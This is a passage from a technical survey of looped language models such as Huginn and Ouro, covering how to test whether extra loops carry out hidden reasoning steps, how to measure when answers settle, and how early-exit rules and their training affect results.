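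Between eight and 16 loops, Huginn's score rises by 11.5 points, from 26.7% to 38.2%, when it writes out a solution, and by 0.3 points when it answers directly. The checkpoints and prompts differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the extra loops mainly help Huginn write better solutions. Small improvements in each written step would be enough to produce the larger gain. If a solution takes five independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 76.8% to 82.5% raises the chance that the whole solution is right from 26.7% to 38.2%. In this calculation, the model never needs to complete more than one step between one written token and the next.

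The third row gives Ouro-1.4B's score at each loop count, including the 23% that Shalev Merin found at four loops. The total gain is 16.5 points, with a 95% interval from 10.5 to 22.5, so it is clearly real, but 13.5 of those points come at loop 2. According to figures that Shalev Merin cites, the same model with written reasoning scores only about 43% after one loop before reaching its 75–77%, so the jump at loop 2 appears both with and without written reasoning.

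Some of Ouro's direct answers could also come from memory, because GSM8K has been public for years. Shalev Merin tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Over four loops, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 9.2% on 500 altered problems and from 10.0% to 18.0% on the 100 originals, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on Ouro having seen the published problems. The lower scores on the altered versions may reflect memorisation, but the new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

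### Comparing GSM8K with control benchmarks

A control benchmark helps distinguish hidden reasoning from general refinement. If the extra loops perform arithmetic steps, GSM8K should gain more from them than tasks that need little or no arithmetic. Shalev Merin makes this comparison with scores that Zhu and colleagues published for HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gains below are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

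| Benchmark | Floor | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 4 | Gain, loops 1–2 | Gain, loops 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answers | about 0% | 6.5% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 55.2% | 71.2% | 74.3% | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | 25% | 41.2% | 60.4% | 67.5% | 19.2 | 7.0 |

All three rows describe the 1.4-billion-parameter base model. Zhu and colleagues report the 2.6-billion-parameter model in a separate table, where HellaSwag gains only 8.7 points between loops 1 and 2. Anyone who took the control figures from that table would wrongly conclude that GSM8K gains more than HellaSwag.

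The GSM8K score rises by fewer percentage points at loop 2 than the score on either control. That rise is 82% of the total gain on GSM8K, compared with 84% for HellaSwag. Between loops 2 and 4, the interval for the GSM8K gain runs from −1.5 to +7.5 points, which includes zero and the gains on both controls. These scores therefore provide no evidence that the extra loops help with arithmetic in particular.

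Answer format can't easily explain the rise on HellaSwag. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the four endings, so the model doesn't have to produce an answer in a particular format. Either a weak first exit or general refinement could produce the rise, and the three benchmarks don't distinguish between them.

The comparison becomes less clear if we measure the gains differently, because the benchmarks have different floors and start at different distances from them. As a ratio, GSM8K's score triples at loop 2, while HellaSwag's rises by 29%. But a quarter of the answers on HellaSwag and MMLU would be right by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is

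A = 0.25 + 0.75k.

By this formula, k rises from 40% to 62% on HellaSwag and from 22% to 47% on MMLU. MMLU's score above guessing more than doubles, which is closer to the tripling on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is imprecise because it starts from only 13 correct answers.

A benchmark score that starts at 90% can rise by at most ten points, so a small gain there doesn't mean that the extra loops did little. One remedy is to measure the share of errors removed. Going from loop 1 to loop 2 removes 14% of Ouro's errors on GSM8K, 36% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU. GSM8K improves least by this measure, but most by the ratio of the new score to the old one. A claim that loops help reasoning more than other abilities should hold on more than one reasonable measure.

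HellaSwag and MMLU are also imperfect controls, because choosing a sensible continuation in HellaSwag can require some inference and MMLU includes mathematics questions. A better control would use the same numbers and answer format as the arithmetic task but require only one step, such as copying a number from the question.

### Testing whether harder questions need more loops

An experimenter can get stronger evidence by varying the number of required steps within one kind of task. If the benefit of extra loops depends on the number of steps, the two factors interact. For questions with one step and questions with four, the interaction between loop counts r and r′ is

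I = [A(r′, 4) − A(r, 4)] − [A(r′, 1) − A(r, 1)],

where A(r, d) is the accuracy at r loops on questions with d steps. Anything that adds the same number of points to both kinds of question cancels out. A change in answer format, for example, should affect them about equally if the format is the same and both scores are far from their floors and ceilings.

Floors and ceilings can easily distort this measure, as two published studies show. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to follow a chain of references back through a string of letters. Running three layers twice instead of once raised accuracy by 2.7 points on chains of 16 hops and by 26.5 points on chains of 32. The unlooped model already scored 97.2% on the shorter chains and could have gained at most 2.8 points, so the difference between the two gains may not reflect a strong interaction. Zhu and colleagues compared six layers run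 once and twice on arithmetic expressions of up to 10, 16 and 24 operations. The gains were 8.7, 29.0 and 15.1 points. The shortest expressions left little room for improvement, and the longest were too hard for either model to solve reliably. Both studies trained a separate model for each condition, so neither measures the interaction for a single checkpoint.

A positive interaction also isn't enough to establish step-by-step reasoning across loops. Suppose the model attempts all the steps at every loop count, and extra loops only raise its chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90%. Accuracy on one-step questions then rises by 10 points. Four-step questions require all four steps to be right, so accuracy on them rises by 25 points, from 0.8⁴ = 41% to 0.9⁴ = 66%. General refinement has therefore produced a large interaction, even though the model didn't use the extra loops to carry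 out additional steps.

The loop count at which each curve rises is therefore more informative. If errors are independent, refinement predicts that four-step accuracy will be close to the fourth power of one-step accuracy at every loop count, after correcting for guessing. A model that follows one step per loop, like the pointer-followers described earlier, would instead stay at the floor on four-step questions until loop 4, however reliable its individual steps were. A rise that comes later for each additional step is much better evidence of sequential computation than a large gain on hard questions.

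### What researchers found inside the states

Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results directly. They gave Huginn 2,000 short calculations such as (9 + 8) × 2, of which it solved only 19%. They ran it for 16 loops and decoded its state after every layer, using both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through Huginn's two final layers before applying the output head.

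The methods could give completely different results for the same state. After the last layer of the shared block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". A researcher using only one of these methods could easily have concluded that a state contained no numbers when it did.

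For their main test, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn first computes 6 and then uses it, the token "6" should rise in the decoded ranking before "7". On average, both rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples their order switched around loop 6, which Lu and colleagues suggest could mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer. They call the evidence for a hidden chain of thought limited, but say their results don't rule one out.

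Shalev Merin's experiments show why a failed search of this kind is weak evidence. Many studies use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a value from the model's state. Shalev Merin tried to recover a digit written in the question from Ouro-1.4B's state at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary probe was right 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This low accuracy alone does not establish that the digit had left no trace in that state.

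To test this, Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit. Subtracting the average state of the ten copies removes everything they have in common. A probe trained on the remaining differences identified the digit 92–97% of the time, even on kinds of question it had not seen in training. The information was present, but the ordinary probe had missed it because the differences between questions were much larger.

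A successful probe can mislead too. The same method could also read details that had nothing to do with the answer, including a number and the colour of some benches. If a probe finds the sum of two numbers in the state, the model may have added them, or the state may contain information about both numbers from which the probe can compute something correlated with the sum.

Shalev Merin therefore built a stricter test from word problems of the form a + b − c, in which someone has some stickers, receives more and then uses some. Changing "gave her" to "took" turns the first step into a − b with almost the same wording. After loop 4, just before the last digit of the answer, Ouro's state contained information that changed with the operation and that copies of the inputs couldn't explain. The signal was small, at less than 1% of the variation that remained after removing those copies and the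 answer. It also can't show whether Ouro first computed a + b, because a state holding the answer and c would contain the same information.

Shalev Merin then tested whether Ouro used this value by replacing the part of the state associated with a + b with the corresponding part from another problem, at the ends of loops 1 to 3. The digit Ouro wrote changed to the other problem's digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% when a randomly chosen part of the state was replaced and 91% when the part associated with the answer was replaced. Shalev Merin considers it unresolved whether Ouro uses a + b.

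The choice of which token to decode also matters. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an unlooped model, for the capital of the country containing a given city. The country was easy to decode at the last token of the prompt, but replacing the whole state there, at any of the layers tested up to layer 20, did not change the answer. Replacing only the country information at the city's token with another country's changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. Lu and colleagues decoded only the last token in Huginn, so they could have missed an intermediate result held at an earlier token.

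### Why a flat curve doesn't rule out hidden reasoning

Lu and colleagues' curve is evidence against the strong claim that Huginn can replace written reasoning with extra loops. If it could, its direct answers on GSM8K should have improved between eight and 256 loops, and they didn't. The model might still carry out some hidden steps.

A looped model may finish the steps a task requires before the first loop count in the sweep. After four loops of its four-layer shared block, Huginn has already applied 16 layers, and even one loop of Ouro-1.4B may be enough for several steps. If the model has reached its answer by the first loop count tested, more loops won't improve it and the performance curve will be flat from the start. Measuring convergence time can show that the answer settled early, but not how many steps the model took to reach it.

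The task may also give no credit for partial progress. A model that can do only two hidden steps will get almost every four-step problem wrong at every loop count, just as a model that can do none would. Including shorter problems in the sweep can reveal an ability that a harder benchmark misses. Without writing anything down, Ouro-1.4B solved 67% of the two-step sticker problems with addition and 77% of those with subtraction, although it manages only 23% on GSM8K.

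Finally, gains and losses can cancel. With extra loops, the model might complete a useful step on some problems and spoil a finished answer on as many others. The paired counts used in McNemar's test would show this, but the accuracy curve alone would not.

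## Measuring when each answer appears and stops changing

Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in an accuracy curve, so it helps to follow each question separately. An experimenter who saved the answer to every question can do this without running the model again.

### Tables of changed answers

The simplest method is to tabulate the questions by their results at two loop counts. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) reports the counts for such a table, using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with an added recurrence, tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. The model got 109 right with one pass per token and 85 right with four.

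| | Right at four passes | Wrong at four passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at one pass | 73 | 36 | 109 |
| Wrong at one pass | 12 | 77 | 89 |
| Total | 85 | 113 | 198 |

The net loss is 24 questions, but 48 results changed. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001.

This recurrence is only partly like a looped block. It applies the same weights on every pass, but each pass starts again from the token's embedding and runs all 62 layers, instead of continuing from the last output. One stored vector per layer links the passes, and the next pass mixes it in at a strength of about 2.4% to 3.5%. These vectors also carry over from one token to the next, so extra passes on early tokens affect later ones. Aviss trained the model at the equivalent of one pass, so two, three and four passes all exceed its trained count. The model also writes text before answering. The table therefore illustrates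 the method well but is weak evidence about looped blocks.

Aviss's results also show how many answers can change for reasons unrelated to the number of passes. Two of the runs used one pass per token but had different batch settings, which can alter the rounding of floating-point sums. One run got 101 questions right and the other 109, with 14 right only in the first and 22 only in the second. So 36 results changed between these two runs, compared with 48 between one pass and four, and we can't confidently attribute any single change to the extra passes. The direction of the changes is more informative, because the 14 to 22 split between the one-pass runs is compatible with chance (p = 0.24) and the 36 to 12 split between one pass and four is not. For models that write long answers, a repeat run at the same loop count gives a useful baseline.

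In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) report the same kind of data for a model that loops in the ordinary sense. They fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B to choose among listed options without writing any text, using eight loops and a training loss after each one. The figures below are percentages of 9,645 test questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Loops compared | Answer changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
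|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 6.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 14.9 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 and 6 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 and 7 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Accuracy rises only from 71.6% at loop 4 to 72.0% at loop 8. Between those loops, however, 4.0% of the answers change from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong. The first column of figures is larger than the other two combined because a wrong answer can change into a different wrong answer, as about 7% of answers do between loops 1 and 2.

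Comparing two loop counts also misses answers that change and then change back. Gan and colleagues followed each question through all eight loops and found that 46.7% were right throughout and 16.7% were wrong throughout. Another 20.0% changed from wrong to right and stayed right, 6.5% changed from right to wrong and stayed wrong, and 10.1% switched more than once.

Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual, as in the earlier example with questions of different depths. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found this in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Averaged over many hard Sudoku puzzles, the model's loss falls smoothly from one pass to the next. On a single puzzle, the loss typically drops quickly to a fairly low value and stays there for many passes. After that, it either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it.

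Ren and Liu conclude that the model is guessing rather than refining its answer step by step. Their curves are good evidence that the answer doesn't improve steadily, but weaker evidence that the model does nothing useful during the plateau, because its state could change in ways that don't affect the loss.

### First-correct loop and convergence time

To say when an answer appears, we need a measure for each question. Let ŷₜ be the model's answer after loop t, y the correct answer, and T the largest loop count in the sweep. Two measures are common:

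first-correct loop = the smallest t for which ŷₜ = y

convergence time τ = the smallest k for which ŷₜ = ŷ_T at every loop t from k to T

The first-correct loop depends on the correct answer, while convergence time depends only on the model's own final answer. Suppose the correct answer is D and the sweep has six loops.

| Answers at loops 1 to 6 | First-correct loop | Convergence time |
|---|---|---|
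| B, C, D, D, D, D | 3 | 3 |
| D, C, D, D, D, D | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, D, E, E, E | 3 | 4 |
| B, C, C, C, C, C | none | 2 |
| B, C, D, E, F, G | 3 | 6 |

The two measures agree only in the first row, where the model reaches the right answer once and keeps it. In the last row, the answer never settles, but the definition still gives a convergence time of 6 because the sweep ends there.

The first-correct loop can reflect a lucky guess. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of eight loops would be right at least once on 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% of questions. With 26 possible letters the figure would be 27%, so the first-correct loop is more reliable on tasks with many possible answers. A real model's answers are not independent from loop to loop, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In SanSi, 11.7% of the answers were right at some loop and wrong at loop 8, and some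 of those were probably luck.

Convergence time can be measured without an answer key, but an answer can settle on the wrong value. Ren and Liu found puzzles on which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's state converged to a fixed point that was not the solution. Wrong answers can also distort average convergence times. Gan and colleagues graded each question's difficulty by how many of three unlooped models answered it correctly. SanSi's answers settled after 1.4 loops on average when all three were right, 2.4 when two were right and 3.0 when one was right. When none was right, the average fell to 2.8. SanSi got 19.8% of those questions right and often kept a wrong first answer, which counts as settling early.

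Convergence time also depends on where the sweep ends. In SanSi, 2.3% of answers settled at loop 8, meaning that they changed between loops 7 and 8, and a ninth loop might have changed some of them again. Only 35.6% of these answers were right, compared with 82.2% of those that never changed after loop 1.

The two measures can differ greatly even when the model computes every answer correctly. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small looped transformers the rules of a simple machine and a list of 32 actions. The model had to report the machine's state and output after each action. When training scored only the last position, the answer at position k first became correct at loop k, but the early answers had lost accuracy by loop 32. Convergence times for the same run would not follow this pattern of one position per loop, because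 the early answers changed again after they were right. To avoid counting lucky guesses, Zhou and colleagues define the first-correct loop for a position as the first loop at which the state and output there are each right in at least 99% of test examples.

### How convergence time grows with input length

A single convergence time is weak evidence of how a model works. If an answer settles at loop 5, the model may have taken five steps, or fifteen steps at three per loop. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how convergence time changes as the input gets longer. They focus on the loops before the answer settles because, in the small models they tested, skipping a single loop never made a correct answer wrong, regardless of how well the model handled longer inputs.

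Most of the tasks use sequences of rearrangements. One element might be "swap the first two of five objects", and the next might be "move the last object to the front". The model must give the combined effect of all the elements up to each position i. Each position therefore has a known correct answer, and the experimenter can measure a convergence time τ(n, i) for position i in an input of length n. The summary measure, τ_max(n), is the latest convergence time at any position.

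Three patterns of growth suggest three kinds of procedure. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Growth of τ_max | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 32 | Suggested procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | Shortcut with a fixed number of steps |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 4 | 5 | Parallel scan |
| Linear | 8 | 16 | 32 | Serial steps |

A parallel scan combines neighbouring elements into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, so doubling the input length adds only one round. A serial procedure works through the elements in order, so doubling the length doubles the number of steps. The measure needs solved inputs at several lengths, and Zhang and colleagues require at least three.

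They measure convergence time only on solved inputs, to separate how a model reaches its answers from how often it is right. But if the model runs out of loops on a long input, it usually gets the input wrong, and that input is excluded from the measurement. The remaining convergence times can't exceed the loop limit T, so if T is too low, a serial procedure's convergence time may appear to level off as inputs get longer.

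To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues built a task that the model has to solve serially. At each position, the model must output whether the bits so far contain an odd or even number of ones, but each loop reveals only one more bit. Convergence time grew by 1.00 loops per additional bit, as expected.

This calibration is a useful check on the measuring code, but the task makes a different result unlikely. The model can't reliably compute the last answer before it receives the last bit, and the run ends about two loops later. The check for a flat slope is less convincing. The comparison models, which were trained with a fixed number of loops, had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the narrow range of lengths they could solve. Zhang and colleagues describe these slopes as bounded by the loop limit, but they are not flat. A slope of 0.4 over a few short lengths is therefore poor evidence for either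 a shortcut or a serial procedure.

### A worked example with permutations

The clearest test case uses S₅, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Zhang and colleagues trained models on pairs of rearrangements first and then on sequences of up to 32, with one loop for each element. Suppose that such a model solves the positions in order, at a speed of v positions per loop. After T loops on an input of length n, the share of correct positions should be

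A = min(1, vT/n).

With v = 1, the formula gives the predictions below. The observed figures are averages over training runs.

| Loops | Length 32, predicted | Length 32, observed | Length 64, predicted | Length 64, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 13% | | |
| 8 | 25% | 26% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 12 | 37.5% | 38% | 18.75% | 19% |
| 16 | 50% | 51% | 25% | 26% |
| 24 | 75% | 78% | 37.5% | 38% |
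| 32 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 51% |
| 48 | | | 75% | 64% |

At length 32 the fit is very close. Guessing among 120 rearrangements would add less than one point to each prediction, which explains some of the small differences. A parallel scan would produce a different pattern, because it would double the solved part of the input each round instead of extending it by the same amount each loop.

These averages alone don't show that the model works from left to right. An accuracy of 51% at 16 loops could mean that it has solved the first 16 positions or a scattered half of all 32. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the unbroken run of correct positions from the start of the input, which they call the computation frontier. In the S₅ models, this frontier advanced by a median of 1.00 positions per loop.

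At length 64, the prediction holds up to 32 loops and then fails. Between 32 and 48 loops, the model should solve another 16 positions, but accuracy rises by only 13 points, or about eight positions. The models had never trained on inputs longer than 32 or with more than 32 loops, and this step exceeds both limits, so the table doesn't show which one matters.

More loops may not close the gap, since at 2.5 times the scheduled number the frontier covered a median of only 56% of the 64 positions. Yet the paper also reports that S₅ models trained this way solved at least 92% of inputs completely at twice the training length. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different runs or loop counts, so it's best to rely on the one-position-per-loop rule only up to length 32.

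The end point of a sweep matters. Another set of small models, for S₄ (the 24 rearrangements of four objects), had trained with only about eight loops at length 32. Their accuracy rose from 38% at four loops to 97% at 16, then fell to 78% at 48. If the sweep had stopped at 16 loops, nearly every answer would have appeared to settle on the right value, although many later changed.

### Speed follows the training schedule

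Zhang and colleagues' main result shows that, at least for their models, the number of loops a model needs does not measure how hard the task is. They trained networks of the same size on the same S₄ task and varied only the number of loops allowed for each length. The last column below is the length divided by the measured speed.

| Loops in training for length n | Training length / training loops | Measured positions per loop | Loops needed for length 32 |
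|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 63 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 32 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 16 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |

The measured speed is close to the training length divided by the number of training loops. Across 23 models, speed was proportional to that ratio raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, so the relationship is nearly linear. The same task can therefore need 8 loops or 63, depending on the training schedule.

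Trained models also change speed when they are trained further on a different loop schedule. Zhang and colleagues took models that solved one position per loop on A₅, a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and trained them further with fewer loops, which doubled their speed to 2.0 positions per loop. S₄ models trained further with more loops slowed from 2.4 positions per loop to 1.2.

A plausible reason is that the loss in these experiments applies only after the last loop, so finishing early does not lower it. But Zhang and colleagues have not shown that training could find faster solutions just as easily under the looser schedules. They present the rule as a pattern they observed.

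The rule also has exceptions:

- On A₅, speed matched the schedule up to two positions per loop but reached only about 2.5 when the schedule called for four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the limit to the cost of learning all 60 × 60 combinations.
- On parity, speed never fell below roughly 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops the schedule allowed. Combining a few bits at once is so simple that a slower procedure would not be any easier to learn.
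- When the number of training loops grew only with the logarithm of the length, the required speed differed between short and long inputs. The small S₄ models settled at about two positions per loop, although the schedule required four on average.

SanSi doesn't follow the rule either. Gan and colleagues trained a version of it on "liar chains", in which each person says that another tells the truth or lies and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. Training used chains of up to eight steps and eight loops, so the rule predicts one step per loop. But the model reached at least 75% accuracy at every chain length up to three steps after one loop, six after two and 11 after four. It probably solves more steps per loop partly because each loop contains 24 layers, compared with two or four in Zhang and colleagues' models, and partly because its training loss applies after every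 loop, which rewards an early answer.

Researchers can reasonably compare convergence times between short and long questions in one model. Comparisons between tasks or models reflect difficulty only if the training schedules match, and even then the size of the block and the placement of the loss can change the result. For example, if arithmetic takes twice as many loops as recall, the cause could be how the developers trained the model.

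### What convergence time leaves open

Convergence time measures when the answer stops changing in the readout, but the computation may have finished earlier. In the pointer example, the block that finds D immediately but can't output it until loop 3 would have a convergence time of 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat convergence time as an upper bound on when the computation ended.

Even the upper bound can fail on questions with few possible answers. Suppose a model outputs "even" until it finishes counting. If the correct answer is "even", the output never changes and the convergence time is 1, however long the count takes. The latest convergence time over many positions is more reliable, because a default answer is unlikely to be right at every position. With 120 possible answers, as in S₅, the problem is negligible.

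A delayed readout is a more serious alternative explanation for the S₅ results. A model could compute all 32 products in the first loop and make one more of them readable in each later loop. The accuracy table would look the same, so ruling this out requires interfering with the computation.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the state at one position after a chosen loop, ran the remaining loops and recorded which answers changed. If the products were already complete, damaging position 8 at loop 8 should not affect the answer at position 20. If the model was still working from left to right, the damage should make that answer wrong, because it depends on the result at position 8.

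The results matched the left-to-right account. In the two models with a full reported grid of positions and loops, damage never spread to earlier positions. Later positions that the frontier had already passed were unaffected, while those it had not yet reached became wrong. The boundary between these two groups moved at the same speed as the frontier in the accuracy data. This is good evidence that later answers depended on earlier states and that the frontier was not just an effect of the readout.

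On their machine task, Zhou and colleagues copied the state at position 8 after loop 8 from a run on one input into a run on another. They read each later answer at the loop where it first appeared. In all 237 usable pairs, in each of ten models, every later answer matched what the machine would have done from the copied state. Patching with damaged states shows that later steps need the earlier one. This swap also shows that the copied state is enough to determine what follows.

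Zhang and colleagues make claims about mechanisms only for models they tested by patching. All of their models have at most about 25 million parameters and learned a single artificial task. They leave Huginn and Ouro for future work, partly because answer format and tokenization would also affect when an answer becomes readable. In Huginn and Ouro, a convergence time that grows with the number of steps would be consistent with serial computation, but ruling out a delayed readout would still require a similar intervention.

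## Interpreting answers taken at early exits

Convergence time can only be calculated after a sweep has finished, because it depends on the answer at the last loop, whereas an exit rule has to decide when to stop while the model is still running. Developers use exit rules to save computation. Whether an early stop is also evidence that the question was easy, or a correct early answer is evidence that the later loops were unnecessary, depends on the rule and on how the developers trained the exits.

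### How exit rules work

The simplest exit rule stops every input after the same number of loops. Other rules compute a number after each loop and stop once it crosses a threshold, or at the last loop if it never does. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compares the most common ones.

| Rule | The model stops when | Uses only outputs |
|---|---|---|
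| Fixed loop | it reaches a set loop count | Yes |
| Entropy | its output probabilities are concentrated enough | Yes |
| Top probability | its preferred answer is probable enough | Yes |
| Lead | its preferred answer is far enough ahead of the second | Yes |
| Output change | its probabilities barely differ from the previous loop's | Yes |
| State change | its hidden state barely differs from the previous loop's | No |
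| Learned gate | its accumulated exit probability is high enough | No |

Entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of answer k. It is 1.39 when four options are equally likely and 0.17 when one has 97% and the others 1% each. An entropy rule therefore stops when most of the probability is on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. The state-change rule measures the distance between sₜ and sₜ₋₁, so it requires access to the hidden state but doesn't require interpreting it.

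Ouro's gate is a small linear layer that reads the state after loop t and produces λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last loop gets whatever probability remains. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at the first three loops. The stopping probabilities are then 10%, 27%, 31.5% and 31.5%. Zhu and colleagues do not draw a loop at random from these. They add the probabilities up (10%, 37%, 68.5%, 100%) and stop at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q. With q = 0.3 the model stops at loop 2, and with q = 0.5 at loop 3. The exit loop therefore depends on a threshold that the user chooses as well as on the gate.

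### Accuracy at the same mean loop count

A fair comparison of exit rules plots accuracy against the mean number of loops. Zhu and colleagues did this for Ouro-1.4B on MMLU. At a mean of 2.5 loops, accuracy was about 64% with the gate from ordinary pre-training and 66% with a gate given extra training on when to stop. The state-change rule came within one or two points of the better gate when the mean was between two and three loops.

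Fixed exits exist only at whole numbers of loops, but stopping a random half of the questions at loop 2 and the rest at loop 3 gives a baseline for an average of 2.5. Ouro's fixed exits score 60.4% at loop 2 and 66.7% at loop 3, so this baseline is 63.6%. The extra training therefore gained about 2.4 points over the baseline. The ordinary gate gained almost nothing over it, although Zhu and colleagues describe the gate as substantially better than fixed exits.

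Popescu and colleagues compared the released gates with simple rules on six benchmarks and both sizes of Ouro. They chose thresholds on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another. The selected simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, including three in which it was also more accurate. Ten of the 12 differences in accuracy were below one point, and no single simple rule was best in every comparison.

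The gain from choosing a loop for each question, rather than mixing fixed exits at random, varies more. On ARC-Easy, Ouro-1.4B's gate scored 82.9% at an average of 2.72 loops, while a random mixture of Zhu and colleagues' fixed exits would give 82.5%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Ouro-2.6B's gate scored 81.1% at an average of 2.49 loops, while the mixture would give 78.3%.

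The problem of missing cache entries returns when a model writes out an answer and its tokens stop at different loops. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro's released code avoids this by running all four loops anyway, so reading the answer early saves no computation. Its own method instead lets later tokens reuse the last entries that the stopped token stored.

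Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version fine-tuned to write long solutions, averaged 48.9% over six benchmarks with two loops for every token and 61.8% with three. When the gate set the number of loops, with a mean of 2.30, the model scored 58.5%. Randomly assigning two or three loops to each question, with the same mean, would be expected to give 52.8%. A report on early exits should say whether the model stopped computing at the exit.

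### Trained and untrained exits

Ouro can answer after one loop because, as noted earlier, its training loss covers every loop. For each token, the full loss is

L = Σₜ pₜ ℓₜ − βH(p),

where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. The last term rewards the gate for spreading its probability over the loops. Without it, Zhu and colleagues explain, later loops would get more weight because they predict better, then improve further because of that weight, until the gate always chose the last loop.

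Nanbeige-4.2-3B is a language model built for two loops, without an early-exit mechanism. When Mishra and colleagues stopped it after one loop, it produced degenerate text and its score fell to zero. Because the model was trained at a single loop count, the readout probably doesn't fit the state after loop 1. That state could hold much of the answer in a form that only the second loop can use, so the zero score doesn't show that the first loop does almost nothing and the second does all the reasoning.

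The zero is also a score for written text, where errors accumulate. If each token has a 5% chance of derailing a solution, a 100-token solution stays on track only 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% of the time. Ouro's results show how much scores for written solutions can differ from multiple-choice scores. The 1.4-billion-parameter base model got 63.9% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, after one loop. The Thinking version, which writes out its solutions, got 2.2% on a set of olympiad problems after one loop and 59.7% after two. The olympiad problems are much harder, and fine-tuning may have changed the first exit, but a score near zero clearly does not imply that the first loop computed nothing useful.

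An exit can also work reasonably well without special training. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) trained small models that run eight layers twice. In the version whose layers send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, about 65% of tokens had output probabilities close to their final values after loop 1. The figure was about 30% at the same depth in a comparable model with 16 separate layers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, because the layers that end the first loop also produce the final output. Their definition of "close" was fairly loose, and the other 35% of tokens would be enough to ruin most long texts.

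An experimenter could learn more about Nanbeige's first loop by using teacher forcing and checking how highly the one-loop output ranks each correct next token. They could also train a new readout on the frozen state, but its success or failure would be as hard to interpret as a probe's.

How developers weight the exits also matters. Popescu and colleagues trained four-layer models, looped up to six times, on arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Some models had a learned gate that weighted the loss at each loop, as in Ouro. Others used fixed weights, either equal or favouring early loops, and stopped by the lead rule. The table gives the mean number of loops needed to reach each accuracy.

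| Loss weights | Exit rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Lead | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Linear gate, drawn towards equal | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Two-layer gate, drawn towards equal | Gate | 4.30 | Not reached |
| Fixed, favouring early loops | Lead | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Linear gate, drawn towards early loops | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate, drawn towards early loops | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

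The gates could have chosen their exits badly, or training with a gate could have produced worse early answers. To separate these explanations, Popescu and colleagues froze the models and fitted new gates. The new gates stopped early with little loss of accuracy on a model trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on a model trained jointly with one, so the weakness was mostly in the states that joint training had produced. The models were small and the task was artificial, but the results show that the weighting of the exits, like the loop schedule, affects how many loops a task needs.

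### Agreement with the final answer

Early-exit studies often report how many early answers match the answer at the last loop. This measures how often exiting early would leave the answer unchanged, but a matching answer can still be wrong.

In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) ran Huginn for 32 loops on 128 questions from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, and took the label with the highest probability as its answer. The answers at loops 31 and 32 agreed on 123 questions (96%), but only 25 of those shared answers were right. Accuracy was 21% at both loops, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

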